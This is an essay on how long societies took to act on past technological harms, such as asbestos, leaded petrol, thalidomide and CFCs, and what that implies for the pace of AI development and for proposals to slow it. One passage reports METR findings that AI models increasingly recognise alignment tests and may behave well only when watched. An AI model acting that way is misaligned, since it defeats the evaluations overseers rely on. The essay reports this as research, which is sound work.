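| Thalidomide in West Germany | 1961 | 1961 | About two weeks | Up to 5 years |
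| Ozone-destroying chemicals, worldwide | 1974 | 1987 | 13 years | 2 to 22 years |
| Greenhouse gases, worldwide | 1979 | None yet | 47 years so far | 13 to more than 61 years |

**Child labour.** In 1784 Manchester doctors investigating a fever at a cotton mill reported that long hours were injuring the children. Parliament limited apprentices' hours in 1802 but left enforcement to local volunteers. The 1833 Factory Act created paid inspectors, so the table uses 1833 as the end date. The end date would be 1918 if the response counted as complete only when Parliament ended part-time schooling for child workers.

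**Sewage.** The physician John Snow published evidence in 1849 that dirty water spread cholera. Parliament funded London's new sewers in 1858, after a summer in which the Thames stank. The sewers were the right remedy, but Parliament chose them largely because most experts still blamed foul air for the disease. The lag between evidence and response was 9 years by these dates. It was 4 years if counted from Snow's investigation of the Broad Street pump in 1854, and 33 if counted from Edwin Chadwick's sanitary report of 1842 to the completion of the sewers in 1875. Many provincial towns, whose death rates were described earlier, waited longer.

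**Asbestos.** Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace the first warning to Lucy Deane, a factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1930 a government study found lung disease in 66 per cent of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. Dust rules followed within a year, so the table shows a lag of one year. But the rules covered only part of the manufacturing process, and by 1968 officials had brought only two prosecutions under them. Stricter limits and licensing came in 1984, and a complete ban in 1998.

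In 1922 a chemist, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead from the exhausts of cars burning leaded petrol would build up in busy streets. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a reduction in the lead content of petrol in 1973, 51 years later. The delay falls to 8 years if it is measured from 1965, when there was evidence of widespread contamination, and rises to 73 years if it is measured from Clark's warning to the end of the phase-out in 1995.

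West German doctors prescribed the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women from 1957. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned its maker that the drug was causing severe birth defects, and the company withdrew it within about two weeks. But the first known affected baby had been born almost five years earlier.

The European Environment Agency dates the first warning about CFCs, ozone-depleting chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, to 1974. Governments agreed to cut them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The response took 2 years if measured from the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 to the protocol, or 22 years if measured from the first warning to the end of production in rich countries in 1996.

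**Greenhouse gases.** In 1965, advisers to President Johnson warned that rising carbon dioxide might cause harm. In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling its concentration in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 3°C. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, and some countries have since cut their emissions deeply, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2025.

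Using the main dates, the average lag is about 49 years for the four oldest cases and about 20 for the three newest, with one still unresolved. This apparent improvement depends on the dates chosen for asbestos and lead. If the asbestos lag is measured from 1930 to 1931 and the lead lag starts in 1965, the average for the older cases falls to 17 years and the improvement disappears.

The choice of cases affects the answer as much as the dates do. The European Environment Agency deliberately chose hazards that people had wrongly thought harmless, so its record leaves out dangers that officials caught quickly. People who had taken part in the events often wrote the accounts. Faster action would also bring more false alarms, although the agency later examined 88 alleged cases of needless precaution and confirmed only four.

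### What makes a response quick or slow?

The missing or shortened limbs that thalidomide caused in babies were hard to miss, and one company could stop selling the drug almost at once. Cholera also acted quickly. Snow linked the Broad Street pump to deaths that had occurred within days, and the local authorities removed its handle the next day, although the outbreak was already fading.

Asbestos was much harder to judge because mesothelioma, a cancer it causes, appears on average about 40 years after exposure. By the time researchers had measured the effect of one level of dust, factories had usually become cleaner, so managers could say the danger was over, and nobody could disprove this for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg also describe workers who cited the healthy pensioners at the company's annual party as proof that the dust was safe, overlooking the workers it had killed.

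Measurement can reveal a harm that has no obvious victim. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe how the industry's leading expert found lead in people who had never worked with it and concluded that such levels were natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had learned to keep stray lead out of his samples while dating the Earth, showed that they were not. He and his colleagues estimated that modern people had about 600 times as much lead in their bodies as pre-industrial people.

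A substitute helps only if someone with influence wants it. Refiners added lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. Alcohol could have done the same, but the companies behind leaded petrol expected to earn less from it. Carmakers' interests changed in 1970, when General Motors announced that it would fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins. By then it had sold its stake in the company that made the lead additive. Blood lead in the average American fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980.

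Having few producers can speed up a response or delay it. The small number of CFC producers made the treaty easier to negotiate and enforce, particularly once the largest manufacturers expected to sell the replacements. But asbestos cartels held back substitutes, and the makers of the lead fuel additive used their control of the market against rival fuels. Greenhouse gases come from almost every business and household, and a country that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with the whole world. Ozone loss was global too, so global scope alone doesn't explain the delay in cutting emissions. Even in the ozone case, Joe Farman, who had led the team that discovered the ozone hole, credited "good fortune rather than good judgement" in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*.

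### Collingridge's dilemma

A technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what it will do. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the harm is clear, people have built their businesses and routines around the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that those who benefit from the technology then obstruct controls.

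Faster adoption makes the dilemma worse if the harm takes just as long to discover. Suppose a product's side effects take ten years to show. If 5 per cent of households own it by then, a ban is a nuisance, but if 80 per cent do, it disrupts the whole economy. Slower adoption would limit the number of people harmed and the resistance to a remedy.

Thalidomide provides unusually direct evidence that delaying a new drug can prevent harm. From 1960 onwards, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve it without better safety data, and the manufacturer was still waiting when news of birth defects came from Germany. The United States had about 17 known cases, mostly from trial samples and pills bought abroad, while West Germany, with less than a third of the population, had several thousand. The delay worked because people in other countries were already taking the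 drug, which revealed the harm. If every country had waited, the harm would have appeared later, though perhaps in a small trial.

Leaded petrol fits the dilemma less well, because the warnings came while the fuel was still easy to control. In 1924 workers making the additive began to hallucinate and die, and New York banned the fuel. The next year its makers suspended sales while a committee of scientists studied 252 drivers, garage staff and factory workers. After seven months the committee found no good reason for a ban but urged the government to continue the research. The government didn't, and for the next 40 years the industry funded all the studies. By the mid-1930s at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead. A slower rollout would have spared many children some exposure, but it would not have led to an earlier ban unless independent researchers had used the extra time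 to look for harm.

### Have lags shrunk as fast as change has quickened?

Medicines allow a fairer test than a handful of famous disasters. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that at least one country withdrew between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of harm to the first withdrawal was 6 years for all the drugs and 3 years for those launched after 1960. A likely reason for the shorter lag is that many countries set up drug-monitoring agencies after thalidomide, according to *Drug safety*, a commentary on the study. But the lag did not consistently shorten among the drugs launched after 1960.

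Societies may have improved more at detecting harm than at acting on it. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that the time from launch to the first published report of harm had shortened. In the larger study, however, drugs whose harms were reported quickly were not withdrawn any sooner after the first report.

Even the improvement in detection may be partly a statistical artifact. A drug launched in 2005 could appear in a list that ends in 2013 only if someone discovered the harm and withdrew the drug within eight years. A drug whose worst effect takes 30 years to emerge would be missing. This bias makes recent lags look shorter than they are, yet Onakpoya and colleagues still found no consistent shortening after 1960. Crawford's comparison has the same weakness, because too little time has passed for a technology from 2000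 to have taken 80 years to control.

Societies probably respond to harm faster than they did in the nineteenth century, especially when the harm appears quickly and has an obvious source. But there is no good evidence that response times have shortened in proportion to the speed of change, which would be necessary to keep the number of unsolved problems level. Improvement is most doubtful for harms that take a long time to appear. Better laboratories can sometimes predict from animal tests that a product will cause cancer, but if they miss it, the first human cases may still take 40 years to appear. By then, a product that would once have taken decades to reach a million people may have reached a billion.

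## How far does this history apply to AI?

People who expect AI to remake the world within a few years cite much the same history as people who expect it to take decades. They disagree mostly about large language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. Companies then train these models further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. If the models change working life as slowly as steam engines did, workers and legislators will have time to respond. But even a thirteen-year response, like the one to ozone loss, may be too slow if the effects arrive as fast as the models' abilities have recently grown.

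### The case for a slow spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning that they expect it to spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* divides the process they describe into four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms choose to use them, and organisations and governments then adapt their procedures and laws. A laboratory might take a month to train a program to read X-rays, but a hospital that buys it still has to decide who checks the results and who is liable for a missed tumour. In an interview with O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Narayanan said that adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models. He put the timescale at decades in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World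 Bank's website.

Steam and electricity fit this account, and so did the American economy in spring 2026. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan reported the journalist Derek Thompson's view that growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate.

But national averages can miss serious harm to workers in one occupation. Telephone operators were only 2 per cent of working American women in 1920, so dialling could ruin many careers without much effect on national unemployment. To find similar harm from AI, researchers would have to compare workers in exposed jobs with similar workers elsewhere. They would also need to look separately at people starting out, because an employer that stops hiring hurts the young first, whereas dialling mostly hurt women who were already operators.

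Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish between an impressive demonstration and a useful product. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had built an operating system from a single prompt, at a cost of $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. They still counted the experiment as evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

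Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. As Kapoor and Narayanan stress, a criminal who uses AI to break into computers doesn't have to reorganise a company first. Māori war parties could likewise use muskets long before New Zealand had factories to make them. In such cases, the danger depends on whether the new ability helps attackers more than defenders. AI could therefore make attacks more dangerous within months, even if it takes decades to change most jobs.

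### If AI is normal, is that good news?

The comparison with earlier technologies can be worrying even if it holds. Early farmers seem to have been somewhat shorter than the foragers before them, and many children died young in Britain's industrial towns, although later generations in both cases eventually became much better off. Similarly, a worker in her forties may not live to enjoy the benefits her grandchildren get from AI.

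The strength of this argument depends on which technologies are included. Farming, iron, fossil fuels and computing all changed how people produced things or how much power some had over others, so it is easy to find people who lost out. Vaccines, sewers and refrigerators helped people almost at once. AI could belong to either group, because its uses include finding tumours, which is more like a vaccine, and replacing clerks, which is more like a power loom.

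Anyone who collects cases to illustrate harm may also exaggerate it. For instance, a claim that a third of Britons worked in factories in 1840 can't be right. Textile mills were by far the largest group of factories, and ten years later they employed about 6 per cent of the workforce.

This history also doesn't show that a slower transition would have been less harmful. Most of the harm from farming seems to have come from living as farmers, not from how quickly people took it up. If AI also brings a bad period before a better one, people living through the bad period might want it to end quickly, provided that speed didn't make it worse.

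### A century of progress in ten years

Garfinkel thought that past change had been gradual, but that AI could resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions if it replaced most human labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains how AI might reach that point and then speed up everything else.

MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the amount of research people can do worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The computing power that developers use to train leading AI models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better methods also cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year, and improvements after the first stage of training may provide a further gain equivalent to tripling computing power each year. They conclude that AI has been improving as if developers had over 30 times as much computing power every year.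 Once AI can do the work of human researchers, total research effort would grow far faster. They think this would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

To show what AI-driven acceleration could be like, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a world in which everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 takes place in the ten years after 1925. Physicists would discover nuclear fission about 200 days before the first bomb test. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a much riskier choice.

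The danger comes from uneven acceleration. If everything sped up equally, including thought and conversation, the same events would simply happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare uneven acceleration to living through the last century's technological changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs. If technology moved ten times as fast and diplomacy did not speed up, those 13 years would bring as much change as 130 years at the old pace. Even the two weeks that thalidomide's maker took to withdraw the drug would bring about five months of change.

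MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. They argue that faster progress would bring special problems and that people should prepare for them now, though they say they are not arguing that it would be worse.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, identifies its main disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, in a loop that would make estimates from earlier technologies irrelevant. As Second Thoughts explains, the fast scenario has a laboratory building superhuman AI in relative isolation, whereas on the slow view progress depends on feedback from real-world use. Past technologies can't settle this disagreement. Steam engines were part of a kind of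 feedback loop, since they pumped water out of the mines that produced their coal, but people still had to design every better engine.

### Do rapid changes get out of control?

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* uses only two premises, to avoid detailed forecasts. The first is that AI is likely to cause more change in a short time than has happened since our species began. The second is that rapid, dramatic change is hard to steer, especially when powerful groups want different things. Together they imply that AI could turn out very badly for people, though they don't establish how likely that is.

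The historical record only partly supports the second premise. Nobody steered the spread of farming or British industrialisation, though both were slow. Meiji Japan changed very quickly, and its government still largely achieved what it wanted. Rivalry seems to have been a greater obstacle to controlling change than speed was, since no Māori tribe could safely wait while its neighbours bought muskets.

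Speed would still matter if it caused harms to overlap. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) considers a future in which no single AI takes over and change is slow enough for people to follow, but they fail to adapt to some of it. AI then causes several harms, such as spreading disinformation, helping people make biological weapons and putting people out of work. Together these do much more damage than they would separately, possibly enough to cause an existential catastrophe. For example, people who have seen many convincing false reports might ignore a genuine warning about an engineered disease.

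Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately leaves out the ways AI could help. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the exponent ζ would be above 1 if developing AI faster made more of these harms coincide. But many harms could also overlap in a slow transition if each went unsolved for decades.

### Choosing the past cases

Estimating how the AI transition will go from how earlier ones went requires a reference class, the set of past cases to compare it with. Only two transitions were on the scale of farming and industrialisation, so no one can work out a reliable frequency from them. A simple rule shows how much depends on which other cases people add. If someone begins with no idea what share of great transitions harm those living through them, and then learns that *h* out of *n* did, the chance that the next one will is

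(h + 1) / (n + 2)

If farming and industrialisation both count as harmful, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 75 per cent chance that the next transition will be harmful too. Adding three more harmful cases raises the estimate to 86 per cent, while adding vaccination, sewers and refrigeration as harmless cases instead lowers it to 43 per cent. The estimate changes with the choice of cases, even though we have learned nothing new about AI. The rule also counts a slight loss of height and a famine as equally harmful, and it assumes that the cases are independent, although several of them depended on industrialisation.

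| Reference class | What happened | What one would expect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, electricity | Decades passed before output rose much, while some trades collapsed | Local disruption, with time for most institutions to respond |
| Farming, industrialisation | Some people did badly for generations before large gains | A long wait for the benefits |
| Muskets in New Zealand | Tribes that armed first attacked those that had not | Danger if one group gets powerful AI well before others |
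| Nuclear weapons | Near misses, but no nuclear attack since 1945 | A new risk of catastrophe that lasts after the transition |
| Vaccines | Rapid benefits | Delay costs lives |

AI could fit several rows at once. For example, an office manager might use it like electricity, while a hacker might use it like a musket. If AI systems eventually pursue aims of their own, a new species may be a more useful comparison than a tool. Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans arriving in Europe, though researchers disagree about the cause.

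The historical record may also make the worst outcomes look less likely than they are. Nobody would be left to record an existential catastrophe, and *AGI and Lock-in* argued that AI may end the succession of human leaders that used to weaken old regimes. The record therefore deserves less weight when judging the risk of catastrophe or lock-in than when judging the risk of unemployment, though neither argument shows that catastrophe or lock-in is likely.

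### Could AI speed up the response too?

The backlog of unsolved problems need not grow if AI shortens response times as much as it speeds up change. This is most plausible for software, because an AI system that finds a security flaw can often help write the fix. Kapoor and Narayanan think testing models before release could also give defenders time to prepare for new abilities.

Other responses depend on things that AI can't easily speed up. AI might predict that a new material will cause cancer, as asbestos did, but it can't make the first cases appear any sooner. Official procedures also cause delays. In 2020 an American committee met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the delay may have been due to a rule requiring regulators to give at least 15 days' public notice. A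 government could drop that rule in an emergency, but outsiders would then have less time to object.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn against leaving every problem to future AI advisers. Some decisions may come before the advisers are good enough, and some solutions may no longer be possible by then. For example, rival governments might agree to share the power AI brings while none of them knows who will gain the most. Once one is clearly ahead, it has less reason to agree, much like the rising state in Fearon's model of war.

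Research on testing AI gives mixed evidence. *Notes*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes an experiment in which AI agents examined 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, passing the test proves little. The abilities that make a model more useful may therefore also make it harder to check. But AI agents did much of the work of identifying this problem, so they were also helping people respond to it.

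### How fast is AI improving?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that seemed to show a sudden acceleration at the company. The figures measure pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham drew two straight lines through the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

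Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each step. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell at an annual rate of about 2 per cent before February and about 14 per cent after it.

It is unclear how much this result means. OpenAI tested 13 models on a small sample of its own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The later model was far more capable because OpenAI had improved the training that comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a similar example. GPT-4o and o3, two earlier OpenAI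 models, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

The acceleration may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), an online commenter argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then used the accumulated research all at once. If so, progress should slow again when those ideas run out, though it may not if AI is now doing much of the research.

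Broader measures show a smaller change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index of many tests grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration in one of its four measures. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic each accelerated once, roughly twofold, at different times. On this account, Anthropic may simply have adopted the same improvement in training methods later.

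According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that two capability indices don't show the break seen in the loss data. To explain the gap, METR hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

AI is also changing work inside the companies that build it. METR's *Notes* cite a report from Anthropic that its contributors now add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. That doesn't mean they make eight times as much progress, but METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, it implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive. None of these figures measures how quickly ordinary workplaces are changing, and adoption there could be slow even if work in the laboratory really had sped up sevenfold.

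### Should developers slow down?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". This rests on the historical claim that safeguards lag behind new technology and that people will use a delay to improve them. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide supports that claim, but the 1925 pause in leaded petrol sales doesn't, because it led to no lasting independent research.

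Anthropic has since begun to slow some of its own work. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's behaviour. It will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help build later ones. This wait can reveal only problems that appear within two weeks, whereas thalidomide's harm went unrecognised for almost five years.

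In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, becomes relative to humans. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, so they could not proceed merely because time had passed, as they could under a fixed delay.

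Part of the case for limiting superintelligence has little to do with speed. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a warning that even a well-behaved system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This warning depends on the claim that a large gap in ability endangers the weaker side, however slowly the gap opens. What happened to the Moriori and the Aztecs gives that claim some support, but their attackers wanted land or wealth, and an AI system might not want to dominate anyone.

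The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026), a commentator on education and technology, dismissed the plan as a fancy way of setting no limits. That criticism would be fair if companies could decide for themselves when they had done enough.

Pachocki suggested using perplexity to decide where the limits should be. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing its loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own, because it misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to manipulate. Companies could also stay within a loss limit and rely more on reinforcement learning, a later training stage that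 rewards successful answers. Lorica notes that this kind of training also has safety problems, and that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train.

Kaplan's objection relies on the historical pattern that people who must meet a target may do so without achieving its purpose. Chinese officials met their grain targets on paper during the Great Leap, and British factories could obey the asbestos rules of the 1930s while many workers kept breathing the dust. A limit based on several measures would be harder to evade, but also harder for rival companies to agree on.

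In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the companies set the pace at all. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down, so Karpf doubts that the company should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is sincere. Leaded petrol is a good precedent for this worry, since the industry funded all the research on the fuel's safety for about 40 years.

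A legal limit on the growth of AI capabilities would also bind companies that had not volunteered for one, but it would work only if officials could check what was happening inside the laboratories. Britain limited child labour for 31 years before it paid inspectors to enforce the rules. A similar delay would be much too long if AI progresses even half as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

### The cost of delay

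Amodei also describes the harm slower progress could do. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Many people suffer when a remedy comes late, as they did in British towns without sewers. This is the strongest reason for speed in medicine, but it isn't a reason for every kind of AI to advance at the same rate.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more worried about the harm government restrictions could do. Controlling nuclear weapons has required inspections, treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has worked partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they think rival states can match the leading models within months. Restrictions on companies would also deprive many honest users of useful tools to stop a few criminals.

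Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening its defences against the attacks that AI makes easier. That depends on governments preparing before a disaster, which the record gives little reason to expect. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and warn that governments that don't may be forced into harsher measures later.

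If only one company delays, it also matters who gets ahead. Amodei fears that if careful developers don't build AI, authoritarian governments will. The musket example suggests that slowing everyone equally can prolong a dangerous lead, while slowing only the leader can shorten it. Whether a shorter lead is safer depends on who is behind and what they would do if they caught up.

A short delay can be worthwhile even if it reduces later risk only slightly. With the illustrative numbers in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a six-week halt to all technological progress would add about 0.0001 to cumulative existential risk. People could offset that by using the time to cut all later risk by about 0.03 per cent. The calculation leaves out patients who would die waiting for a treatment, and it assumes that people can reduce risk. Amodei (2026) makes the same assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier,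 Part 2* when he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that adoption is the bottleneck, delaying a new model may harm patients less than it seems. A hospital that needs ten years to adopt the AI already available may hardly notice if the next model is six weeks late. A criminal could use that model at once, so the same delay would give defenders six more weeks to prepare. But this benefit would disappear if a rival developer released an equally capable model in the meantime.
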